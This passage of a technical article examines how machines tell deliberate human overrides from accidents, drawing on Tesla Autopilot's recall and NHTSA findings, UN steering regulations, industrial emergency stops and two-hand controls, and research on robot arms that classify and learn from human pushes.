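The time between override and crash may vary somewhat more than these cases suggest, because slower cases are more likely to be left out of this category. If a driver runs off the road half a minute after an accidental override, investigators may see only bad steering. Calling the overrides "inadvertent" is also an inference. The logs record what a driver did to the wheel but not why, and NHTSA says only that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer". Some may have steered on purpose and then let go, believing the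 car would continue steering.

The 111 crashes also don't show how often an accidental override leads to a crash, because nobody knows how many ended with the driver regaining control and carrying on. The crash count is incomplete too, because Tesla's remote data mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. According to NHTSA, only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment.

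### When only half the system switches off

When a driver overrode the steering, Autopilot only partly disengaged. Autosteer stopped, but cruise control stayed on. A driver who hadn't noticed the override had little reason to suspect it, because the car kept its set speed with no foot on the accelerator. This is mode confusion, and it resembles the loss of altitude hold on Eastern 401.

If cruise control had stopped too, the car's state would have been clearer, because the driver would have felt the car slow down. A car slowing at 2 metres per second squared loses about 14 km/h in two seconds, which is hard to miss. But by then a car heading one degree off course would have reached the edge of its lane, so the slowdown might come too late for a driver who needs a second or two to look up and steer. Slowing without warning in fast traffic also risks a collision from behind.

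An attentive driver would probably have corrected many of these drifts without help. NHTSA names "driver disengagement, coupled with the Autopilot system design" as the key contributor. The two causes reinforce each other, because drivers who are looking at a phone or reaching into the back are more likely to knock the wheel and less likely to notice that the steering has stopped. In terms of the threshold formula, accidental pushes are most common when yielding to them does the most harm. A designer who assumes the driver is supervising will underestimate the harm of false triggers and set the threshold too low for drivers who aren't.

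### Switching off or pausing

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' level 2 systems. When a driver tried to steer by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

Autosteer's resistance filters out light accidental pushes, and once Autosteer is off it stays off, so a driver who has really taken over doesn't have to push against it again a few seconds later. But the same design makes small corrections a nuisance. A driver who wants to move slightly away from a lorry has to push through the resistance and then switch Autosteer back on. After a few such experiences, many drivers would presumably learn to leave the wheel alone. NHTSA warned that the design "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task", and a level 2 system depends on that involvement.

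If a car resists the driver and then suddenly stops resisting, it could also lurch as the MD-11 did, though on a smaller scale. NHTSA doesn't report that Teslas did this.

Pausing the steering makes an accidental bump much less serious. If lane centring returns a second later, the car may still be in its lane, and the driver may never need to know what happened. Drivers can also make small corrections freely, which gives them more reason to keep their hands on the wheel. But the system can miss a real takeover. If a driver steers towards the hard shoulder because a passenger is ill, then relaxes their grip, the car may steer back towards the middle of the lane. The driver also has to keep track of a function that pauses and resumes by itself. If the bump has already sent the car over the line, the system may not be able to find its lane and resume.

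The rival design looks better for level 2 cars, because drivers make small corrections all the time and can still turn the system off with a button or the brake. But NHTSA didn't publish a count of accidental-override crashes for the rival systems. Researchers could get better evidence from a simulator experiment than from the crash files by assigning each design to a different group of distracted drivers, disturbing the wheel, and counting how many cars leave the lane.

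### The recall and the optional fix

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and listed drivers who "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled" among the risks. It also wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

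NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a software update with five parts. Four concerned stricter attention checks, suspensions for repeated inattention and larger alerts. The fifth, aimed at mode confusion, gave drivers a new way to switch Autopilot on. Previously, they had started cruise control and Autosteer in two steps. With the "single-pull" setting, one action starts both, and an accidental steering override cancels both. The car then slows down, which is meant to alert the driver that they have to steer.

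An undated version of Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, part of the owner's manual, confirms the difference for cars with a "click" control. A manual steering override leaves cruise control on if the driver has selected Double Click, but cancels it as well if the driver has selected Single Click. The table compares the two settings with the rival design.

| Driver's action | Autopilot, two-step setting | Autopilot, single-step setting | Rival systems |
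|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks the wheel hard by accident | Steering stops, speed control continues | Both stop and the car slows | Steering pauses, then resumes |
| Makes a small correction | Autosteer resists; a firm enough push switches it off | The same, but the push also cancels speed control | Steering pauses, then resumes |
| Takes over the steering for good | Speed control continues until the driver cancels it | Both stop | Steering may resume when the driver relaxes |

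On cars that received the fix by update, however, the single-pull setting was off by default. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that they could change it while driving. One argument for leaving it off is that someone who has driven for years with cruise control staying on after a steering override could find the sudden slowdown alarming, and might be confused in a new way. But if the setting is optional, two people who share a car may not know which setting the other chose, and the same push on the wheel will do different things depending on the setting. The A300's pilots had a similar problem with a threshold that changed with the autopilot's mode.

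On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a follow-up query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy. The agency had already identified 20 such crashes, of which 9 were frontal collisions, 6 involved poor grip and 5 involved accidental overrides.

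Five out of 20 is 25%, almost the same share as the 24% before the recall, but that doesn't show that the fix failed. With so few crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and the share could stay the same even if the total number of crashes fell. It is also unclear whether any of the five drivers had turned on the single-pull setting. If none had, their crashes are evidence against making the fix optional but don't show how well it works.

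NHTSA gave Tesla until 1 July 2024 to provide the missing information, including how many cars had the setting turned on each week, whether Tesla had tested it with people, and why it wasn't the default. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, so the query may still be open. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or 98.8% of those recalled, but a car is included whether or not its owner has ever turned on the single-pull setting.

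From January 2026, new Teslas came with cruise control but without Autosteer, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Buyers who want the car to steer have to pay for Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which RQ24009 doesn't cover. Carscoops' *Tesla Quietly Kills Standard Autopilot* adds that existing owners keep the features they bought, so the older cars still have Autosteer. In mid-2026 Tesla still offered the choice between single and double activation on cars equipped for it, under the new name "Self-Driving Activation".

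### What the UN rules require

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA usually acts after problems appear. Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations approve a design before sale, so those regulations have to define an override in advance.

UN Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment, the oldest of the three relevant texts, requires that the driver be able to override a steering assistance function at any time by a deliberate action. Like the FAA's definition for autopilots, this requirement depends on the person's intention.

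Regulation No. 157 gives more detail on how a car should judge this. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, where the car drives and the driver may be doing something else. UNECE requires the driver's steering to take priority when it exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must include both a force and a duration, but the regulation gives no figure for either. The threshold must also vary with conditions such as the driver's attentiveness, and the manufacturer must justify the variation to the testing body.

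The car checks whether the driver is attentive during the steering input. A driver counts as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movement is mainly directed towards driving. This helps the car interpret torque, since the same push on the wheel can mean different things depending on where the driver is looking.

An invented example shows how much adjusting the force threshold to the driver's attention could help. Suppose accidental pushes at the rim average 10 N and deliberate ones 34 N, each with a standard deviation of 8 N, and that the two errors are equally harmful. If accidental and deliberate pushes are equally common while the driver watches the road, the best threshold is 22 N. If accidental pushes are 20 times as common while the driver looks at a phone, it rises to about 30 N. Raising the threshold to that level cuts the share of accidental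 pushes that take effect from 6.7% to 0.6%, but the car would ignore 31% of deliberate ones. The regulation's timing reduces this problem, because a driver who looks up and grabs the wheel becomes attentive again and the threshold can fall back. UNECE doesn't specify which way the threshold should move, but the formula suggests raising it when the driver is inattentive.

Regulation No. 157 also prohibits the partial disengagement that NHTSA found in Teslas. When the lane-keeping system switches off, the car may not change automatically to another function that continuously controls its speed or steering. It may reduce its steering support gradually to get the driver used to steering again. The car must give the driver a visual signal, and also a sound unless it already gave one while asking them to take over. A steering override switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel,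 so a knock from a knee shouldn't be enough.

The driver's priority has one large exception. The system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This would stop a sleepy driver from swerving into the next lane, but it would also stop a driver from steering into a lesser collision to avoid a worse one that the car hasn't detected.

Level 2 systems such as Autopilot fall under a newer text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which treats overrides differently. It defines an override as any action by the driver "to temporarily intervene" through the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering. The assistance may stay active during the override, as long as the driver's input has priority. The car may also allow small steering corrections, for instance to avoid a pothole. The regulation therefore permits the rival systems' approach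 of pausing and resuming.

A "temporary" override ends differently depending on the pedal. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system may not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, it resumes by itself. This fits what drivers usually mean, since braking often signals that something is wrong and accelerating usually means that the driver wants to go faster for a while.

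For steering, Regulation No. 171 caps the effort needed to override the system at 50 N, about 11 lb, or 9.5 newton-metres on the 19 cm wheel. This protects drivers from a missed override, but the override clause sets no minimum to protect them from a false trigger. That is reasonable if the driver is supervising, as the regulation assumes, and can catch a false trigger. To support this assumption, UNECE requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. Most of the accidental-override crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail happened less than five seconds after the override.

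Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to avoid mode confusion and to keep drivers aware of the current mode. When the driver switches the system off, the car may not fall back automatically to another continuous speed or steering function. But the override clause only requires a steering input to override the steering assistance, so speed control may stay on. The regulation comes closest to addressing the Tesla problem in the narrower case where the driver's override has taken the car outside the speeds at which the system may assist. The manufacturer must then keep the situation controllable, for example by not ending steering support while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

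## How do safety engineers build switches that respond only to intent?

Drivers and pilots use a steering wheel or control column for ordinary operation as well as for overrides, but a factory machine can have controls that only start or stop it. Designers can choose the shape and position of these controls and how people operate them, so they can make a dangerous command require a movement that people rarely make by accident. Engineers require strong evidence of intent to start a machine but very little to stop it, because on most machines an unnecessary stop wastes a few minutes, while a missed stop can result in someone losing a hand.

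### The red button

The usual emergency stop is a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background. The international standard for it, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop function be available at all times and override all others in every operating mode. The A300's autopilot would not have met these requirements, because a push could not disengage it in go-around mode.

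ISO also requires a design in which nobody has to consider the effects before pressing the button. Meeting this requirement depends mostly on how the rest of the machine is designed. If cutting the power would release a heavy workpiece, the designer has to prevent this, for instance by keeping the magnet that grips it switched on.

An emergency stop button that is easy to hit is also easy to hit by accident, so some makers put a protective collar around it. The European Commission's guidance for EU countries, *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), allows collars only if they don't make the button harder to reach, because a split-second reaction may be crucial. The regulators therefore tolerate some false triggers to avoid missed overrides. A full collar is in principle unacceptable, although a maker can try to show by testing that a particular one is suitable.

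Once someone presses the button, it latches mechanically and stays down. A brief slap therefore has the same effect as a long press, and the person can run. The stopped machinery can't be started until someone deliberately resets the button by releasing it. Releasing it must not start the machine, which requires a separate command. The standard's previous edition (ISO, 2006) required both the latch and the manual reset.

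The two steps protect people whom the person at the button can't see. Suppose a worker presses the stop button and reaches in to free a trapped sleeve, and a colleague at another panel presses start. The latch blocks that command. If the colleague then releases the stop button, thinking somebody hit it by accident, the machine still doesn't move, so the colleague has another chance to notice the worker. ISO's standard also calls for instructions to inspect the machine before resetting it.

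### Cutting the power at once, or braking first

Braking a machine with its motor can stop it faster than cutting the power. A conveyor moving at 2 metres per second stops within half a metre if its motor brakes it at 4 metres per second squared, but travels 2 metres if the power is cut and friction slows it at 1 metre per second squared. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 therefore defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and wenglor's *Stop Category* summarise.

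| Category | How the machine stops | Power after the stop | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The drives bring it to a controlled stop | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The drives bring it to a controlled stop | On | No |

A category 1 stop depends on the drives working a little longer. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes one in which the motors brake the robot and the power goes off after about one second. A category 0 stop doesn't rely on the motors, so it suits a machine whose drives may be faulty. A category 2 stop suits a pause in normal work because it leaves the machine ready to continue, but a control fault could then set it moving again.

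### A switch for people who panic

Technicians often program an industrial robot while standing next to it, using a hand-held control called a teaching pendant. If the arm swings towards them, they may have no time to find a red stop button. The pendant therefore has an enabling switch, and the robot can move only while the technician holds it.

The US robot standard ANSI/RIA R15.06, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*, requires a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they release the switch or squeeze it further. The standard cites tests which found that a frightened person may either let go or clench their hand. A simpler switch that stops the robot only on release would work if the technician fainted or dropped the pendant, but the robot would keep running if they clenched their hand.

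An enabling switch triggers a stop unless it is held with a steady, moderate grip, so it avoids the usual override problem of telling a deliberate stop from an accident. Greater force wouldn't be a reliable sign of intent, since the hardest squeeze is probably the least considered one. Too much or too little force on the switch leads to a stop, whereas too much force on the wheel of an older Tesla could leave the car driving on without steering assistance.

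A technician who clenches in fright and then relaxes moves the switch from fully squeezed, through the middle position, to released. If passing through the middle counted as permission, the robot could move again just as the person was recovering. Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device* describes a switch whose contacts stay open as the technician releases it from the fully squeezed position.

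Under the international standard for these switches, as IEC (2020) summarises it, holding the switch correctly only allows a separate control to start the robot. Letting go stops the robot and blocks a new start.

### Keeping both hands on the buttons

A power press can crush its operator's hand even when the operator starts it deliberately, so the designer also has to know where the hands are. A two-hand control solves this by requiring the operator to keep a button pressed with each hand while the press closes.

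The first edition of ISO 13851, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2002), requires the operator to press two buttons within 0.5 seconds of each other in the strictest of its three types of control. Releasing either button stops the output, and the operator must release both before starting again. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2019), still requires synchronous pressing and lists as its main revision a change to how engineers rate the control system's reliability.

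Suppose something knocks each of a press's two buttons for a moment at random, on average once an hour. If the press needed only one button, it would start by accident about once an hour. If it needs both buttons pressed within half a second of each other, independent knocks would start it only about once in 3,600 hours. Releasing either button stops the press, so if each hand slips off its button once an hour, the press stops twice an hour.

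The calculation fails if one event presses both buttons. A falling board or a leaning body could do that, as could an operator who uses the hand and elbow of one arm to keep the other hand free. ISO's standard has separate clauses on preventing the use of one hand, an elbow, a forearm, a knee or a hip.

Operators could also tape one button down. The weakest type of control may omit the rule about releasing both buttons, and without that rule they could then run the machine with one hand. With the rule, the machine can make at most one stroke, because the taped button never comes up. The half-second limit prevents even that stroke unless the operator presses the other button almost as soon as the first goes down.

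The buttons also have to be far enough away that a hand can't reach the danger point before the press stops. ISSA's *Two-hand controls* (2020), a leaflet from the machine-safety section of the International Social Security Association, gives the distance as

S = K · T + C

The minimum distance between the buttons of a two-hand control and the danger point is the speed of a reaching hand, which engineers take to be 1,600 mm per second, multiplied by the response time of the whole system, plus an extra distance. That extra distance can be zero if the buttons are shrouded, but otherwise it must exceed 250 mm. A press that stops in 0.2 seconds therefore needs buttons at least 320 mm away with shrouds, or more than 570 mm away without them. If worn brakes lengthen the response to 0.3 seconds, each distance grows by 160 mm and the old position is no longer safe. A two-hand control protects only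 the person using it, so a helper can still have a hand in the press.

### A pattern that accidents don't produce

Some commands are so dangerous that even two buttons are too little evidence of intent. The extreme case is detonating a nuclear weapon. *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* (1993) describes the principle used by engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a signal that communicates intent unambiguously and that normal conditions and a broad range of accidents are unlikely to imitate.

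In *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, Sandia's Brewer calls the general idea "incompatibility", which means using energy or information that nothing will duplicate inadvertently. The US Department of Energy requires the chance of a premature detonation to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Brewer argues that only several independent safeguards together can justify such figures, so the signal doesn't have to provide all the safety alone.

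A long pattern helps because chance matches become rare very quickly as symbols are added. If a fault produced random yes-or-no symbols, it would match a given pattern of 20 symbols about once in a million attempts, because there are 1,048,576 possible patterns of that length. But real faults aren't random in this way. A stuck component may repeat the same symbol indefinitely, so it would produce a pattern of 20 identical symbols far more often than chance would. *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, another Sandia report, warns that such calculations can be misleading, because the probability depends on the other traffic on the channel and analysts often neglect the dependence between symbols.

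In *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems*, Sandia engineers apply the same principles to a civilian device, the control system of a gas furnace.

A long pattern suits a dangerous command because failing to send it usually does little harm, and the person can try again. The same pattern would make a bad stop button. A calm person who enters each symbol correctly 99% of the time would get all 20 right in only 82% of attempts. At 95% per symbol, which may be generous for somebody in a panic, the figure falls to 36%. Even a perfect attempt takes ten seconds at two symbols per second.

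A broken wire can safely block a dangerous command, but it can also block a stop command that relies on sending a signal. Designers therefore often have the machine run only while a healthy signal is present. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies this principle to protective devices such as light curtains, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. The failure or absence of a component must stop the machine or prevent it from starting.

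### When workers disable the safeguards

False triggers weaken the case for making machines easy to stop. Each one interrupts somebody's work, and a worker who has had enough of them can disable the safeguard entirely by bridging a switch, removing a guard or taping down a button.

In a study by German accident insurers, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined roughly 200 machines. According to DGUV, the insurers' association, the experts estimated that people had bypassed safeguards, permanently or temporarily, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. Most of the tampered machines were recent models, so old technology wasn't the explanation. In some cases the supplier had explained how to bypass the safeguards and even provided the tools.

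A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest, and 57% thought bypassing had declined over ten years. The average is lower than the 2006 finding, but DGUV's later report describes that finding as applying to metalworking machines. The newer estimate for the wood and metal industries is 39.6%, which would mean little or no progress there.

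Both surveys rely mainly on estimates by safety staff, who may not see everything and may be more likely to answer if bypassing worries them. They also cover guards and protective devices in general, and don't measure how often people disable emergency stops. Still, the answers support the idea that workers bypass what gets in their way. When asked which tasks most often lead to bypassing, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52% setting up and 51% repairs. All of these tasks may require someone to watch a moving machine closely. About 45% said people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, but only 15% said so of devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance.

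Managers' tolerance of bypassing also seems to matter. Where managers tolerated it at least sometimes, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported that bypassing had caused an accident, against 17.9% elsewhere. These are correlations, and badly designed machines might lead to both more tolerance and more accidents. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) reports that safety experts attribute around a quarter of accidents on stationary machines to bypassing alone.

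Designers have to account for bypassing when they choose a threshold, because false triggers lead workers to bypass a safeguard, which then misses dangerous events. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard misses 2% of dangerous events when active, and workers bypass it on 5% of machines. A more sensitive version misses only 0.1% when active, but stops the machine so often that workers bypass it on 27%. If all the machines are equally dangerous, the first version fails to act in 6.9% of dangerous events and the second in 27.1%. A designer who tests only working safeguards would choose the second version and make the factory more dangerous.

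One remedy is to give people a safe way to do the job that the safeguard obstructs. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes with an enabling switch or a control that runs the machine only while someone holds it. A technician can then open a guard, watch the mechanism move, and stop it by letting go. The EU regulation requires manufacturers, where possible, to allow access to the work area without removing a guard or disabling a protective device.

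DGUV's respondents most often chose "intelligent safeguards" (72%), such as cameras that tell a person from a machine. These improve sensitivity rather than just moving the threshold. Clear commitment from management came second, at 67%.

Designers can also make some stops easier to recover from than others. When a safeguard such as a light curtain stops a machine, the machine must stay stopped until it is safe to restart. The standards clause *Manual reset function* requires a separate manual reset in these cases only if the risk assessment calls for one, so someone who briefly breaks a beam may not have to walk back to a panel. An emergency stop always requires a manual reset, which is reasonable because a person has judged that something is wrong.

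### When stopping is the dangerous command

ISO's emergency-stop standard doesn't apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Where it does apply, the button must not interfere with functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

Sometimes engineers can change a machine so that stopping is safe, which lets them make it easy to stop. A crane that dropped its load whenever the operator let go of the control could kill someone. The EU regulation requires that loads neither fall freely nor creep dangerously when the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine. For lifts that carry people, the stopping action must not harm the occupants, and the doors must stay closed if the lift stops between floors where someone could fall out.

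An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by stopping it, and switching off its engines is itself dangerous. During heart surgery, a heart-lung machine pumps and oxygenates the patient's blood, so an accidental stop could kill the patient within minutes. Its off switch needs the same kind of protection against accidental use as a press's start buttons, while a command to keep pumping should be easy to give.

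The asymmetry therefore favours whichever command leads to the safer state, and for some machines the safer state changes from moment to moment. A surgical robot can probably freeze safely while its instruments are clear of the patient. If one is holding a blood vessel, freezing might tear the vessel when the patient moves, and letting go might start a bleed. No fixed response to a single button is safe in both situations, so either the surgeon has to think before pressing it or the robot has to work out which response is safe.

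## How can a robot tell a correction from a bump, and what should it learn from each?

People can push any part of a robot arm that works beside them, on purpose or by accident, so its override channel is its whole surface rather than a steering wheel or control column. A push may also show how someone wants the rest of the job done, such as by carrying a cup lower over the table. The designer has to decide what the arm does during a push and what, if anything, it does differently afterwards.

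### Feeling a push through the joints

Most commercial arms measure the torque at each joint. Software can also calculate the torque that the arm's own weight, motion and friction should produce. The difference is an estimate of the torque that comes from outside:

τ_outside = τ_measured − τ_model

*Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) combines the differences at all the joints into one number and smooths it over time. The software registers a contact only when this number stays above a threshold for several readings in a row.

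A push on the forearm loads the joints between the forearm and the base but has little effect on the wrist. The software therefore uses the last joint with a significant torque difference to identify which segment the person pushed. It then searches along that segment for the contact point and force that best reproduce the measured torques.

The researchers tested this on a seven-joint Franka arm while a person pushed, pulled and tapped it in several places. The method detected all five contacts. The torques it predicted from its force estimates were off by 0.665 newton-metres on average, about the torque that a 2-newton push produces 33 cm from a joint. This checks the force estimates only indirectly, because there were no force sensors at the points of contact.

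### Deliberate or accidental?

A force estimate doesn't show whether the person meant to push. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to work this out. The first detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the second classifies the contact as intentional or accidental. Both use the strength of the force but not its direction. They are recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier readings, so they can also use changes in the force over time.

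Some tasks, such as wiping a table, involve contact even when nobody touches the robot. The researchers recorded five runs of such a task without human contact, modelled the expected forces, and subtracted them before checking whether a person was touching the robot.

The robot then responds in one of three ways. If someone deliberately pushes its hand, the arm lets the person guide it. If someone deliberately pushes another part of the arm, the joints shift while the hand stays on its task. If the contact is accidental, the arm moves away to a safe distance, roughly 0.4 metres or more from the person.

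The researchers tested the networks on a seven-joint Kinova Jaco2 arm, with a camera to locate the contact. They trained the first network on about 870 seconds of readings and the second on 313 seconds. The table gives the share of individual readings that each network classified correctly.

| Task | Person who supplied the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Detect human contact | 93.7% | 88.7% |
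| Separate intentional from accidental | 89.3% | 81.6% |

With new people, the second network did worse on accidents than on deliberate contacts. Lippi and colleagues don't label which side of their results table shows the true class, so each error rate has two possible values. The network mistook 27% or 34% of accidental readings for intentional ones, and 11% or 19% of intentional readings for accidental ones. Some of these errors come from the start of a contact, when the network has too few readings to classify it. In a demonstration, the robot recognised a deliberate push in under a second, so its accuracy may be higher for whole contacts than for individual readings.

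The accidental contacts in the training data were staged, so they may also have been easier to recognise than real ones. A person who bumps into a robot for an experiment probably moves differently from one who hasn't noticed it.

Confusing a bump with a correction usually does less harm here than on an autopilot, because the robot changes its motion either way. If it mistakes a bump for a correction, it yields to the person's body. The opposite mistake makes it back away from someone who is trying to guide it, which is frustrating but seldom dangerous unless the arm is holding something hot or has little room to retreat.

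### What did the person want?

A robot that correctly recognises a deliberate push may still not know what the person wants. In the 2025 system from Song and colleagues, the arm simply bends its path in the direction of the push and then returns to its original goal. A harder push bends the path further and for longer. In one test, an operator steered the arm around a computer case that its camera had missed. The third push was deliberately strong and sent the arm further than necessary, so the operator pushed it back down to save time. The researchers set the arm's sensitivity by hand and note that this setting may not suit everyone.

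A follow-up system distinguishes between several kinds of request. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, trained a network to sort brief pushes into five commands:

- Guide: shift the path in a given direction.
- Yield: keep a wider safety margin.
- Slow: reduce speed.
- Stop: hold the current position.
- Switch: go to the other of two possible targets.

The dataset had 500 episodes on a seven-joint arm, with contacts lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds, and 15% of the arm's trajectories were kept for testing. The network's average F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 0.904 out of a perfect 1. The network most often confused Guide with Yield, because people push sideways for both.

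Most of the information came from the context. With only the arm's speed and the strength and direction of the force as inputs, the network scored 0.583. Adding the contact's distance from the edge of the work area raised the score to 0.712, and adding whether the push pointed towards either target raised it to 0.841. On rearranged workspaces, a version that described each push relative to the arm's direction of travel scored 0.871, while one that used fixed room coordinates scored 0.614.

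The result for Stop matters most for an override channel. The network recognised 88.9% of Stop pushes and misclassified the rest, about one in nine. That error rate may be acceptable for a convenient pause, but it is far too high for an emergency stop. Song and colleagues distinguish their Stop, a software hold that the person ends by tapping the arm repeatedly, from a hardware safety stop.

TATIC also has no category for accidents, so when a knock is strong and long enough to register as a contact, TATIC classifies it as one of the five commands. Running a classifier like the one from 2021 first would help, although the errors of the two stages would add up.

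### A push as evidence about a goal

Many robots yield to a push but return to their old plan as soon as the person lets go, like the cars that pause lane centring and then resume it. Someone who wants the robot to carry every cup lower has to keep pushing it down. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that a deliberate push is evidence that the robot has the wrong goal, so the robot should revise the goal and replan the rest of the task.

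This requires a model of how people push. The usual one assumes that people tend to choose pushes that serve their goal, but not perfectly:

P(push | goal) = e^(β · Q(push, goal)) / Σ e^(β · Q(any push, goal))

Q measures how well the task would go under that goal if the person made that push. The sum covers everything the person could have done, including doing nothing. The parameter β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they push at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best push. Losey and colleagues in effect fix β at 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar model in which the robot estimates β.

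The robot then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the push given that goal, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup considers two goals, "keep it low" and "take the shortest path". It gives the first a probability of 10%, the starting value in one of Losey and colleagues' simulations. The other numbers are invented. The person can push down or do nothing. Doing nothing has a value of 0 under both goals. Pushing down has a value of 1 if they want the cup low and −1 if they want the shortest path.

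With β = 1, the probability of a downward push is e/(e + 1), or 73%, if the person wants the cup low, and 27% if they want the shortest path. After one push, the probability of "keep it low" is

(0.10 × 0.73) / (0.10 × 0.73 + 0.90 × 0.27) ≈ 0.23

The table shows this probability after further independent pushes and for other values of β.

| β | After one push | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
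| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 45% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |

At β = 0, the robot treats every push as a random disturbance and learns nothing from it. In this example, one push from a person with β = 3 counts as much as three from a person with β = 1. The pushes have to be independent, as repeated force readings on a control column do, so the software shouldn't count one long lean as three pushes.

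A real arm can't evaluate every goal and every push in time, so Losey and colleagues use an approximation. They describe the goal as a set of weights on features such as the cup's height and its distance from a laptop. The software works out what path the push implies, compares its features with those of the planned path, and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights + α · (features of the implied path − features of the planned path)

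Here α sets how fast the robot learns. If the push brings the cup closer to the table, the robot gives closeness more weight and replans. Because it has learned a preference and not just a new path, it will also carry the cup lower over a second table.

### Learning more than the person meant

It is hard to push a seven-joint arm so that only one aspect of its motion changes. Someone who pushes the arm down to lower a cup may also tilt the cup, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the push will infer that they want it tilted. The person then has to correct the robot again to undo this.

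Losey and colleagues address this by having the robot assume that each push is meant to correct only one feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. They tested this with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body. On average, this person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it learned from all features at once, and during 3.56 when it learned from one at a time.

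They also ran two studies with people and a Jaco2 arm. In one, ten people corrected a robot that carried a cup at the wrong angle, too high or over a laptop. The robot that learned from corrections needed significantly less force and less interaction time than one that yielded but didn't learn, and it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they didn't find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

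The other study compared the two ways of learning with twelve participants. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, learning one feature at a time gave a more accurate final goal. When only the height was wrong, the robot using this method was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. The time and force they put into corrections didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

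These studies support learning from deliberate pushes, but they don't test what happens after accidental ones. The robot always started with a wrong goal, and the researchers told people what to correct. Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. In an ordinary kitchen, where a robot might be right most of the time and people sometimes bump into it, the same method could make the robot's behavior worse.

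### Corrections the robot can't explain

Learning one feature at a time doesn't help if the person cares about a feature the robot doesn't have. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot whose features include the distance to the table but not the cup's angle. A person twists the arm to keep the cup upright, which also changes its height. An ordinary learner treats this as a request about height. In their demonstration, it learned a preference the person didn't have, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

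Their solution is to estimate β from the push itself. The software asks how efficiently the person achieved the change in the features it knows about:

β = k / (2λ · (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the actual push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ sets how much effort matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the downward part of a push changes the cup's height. If 9.5 newtons of a 10-newton push are directed downward, little effort is wasted, and the difference between the squares of u and u* is about 10. If only 3 newtons are directed downward, the difference is 91 and the estimate of β is about nine times lower. The person probably wanted something other than to lower the cup, because that push is an inefficient way to do it.

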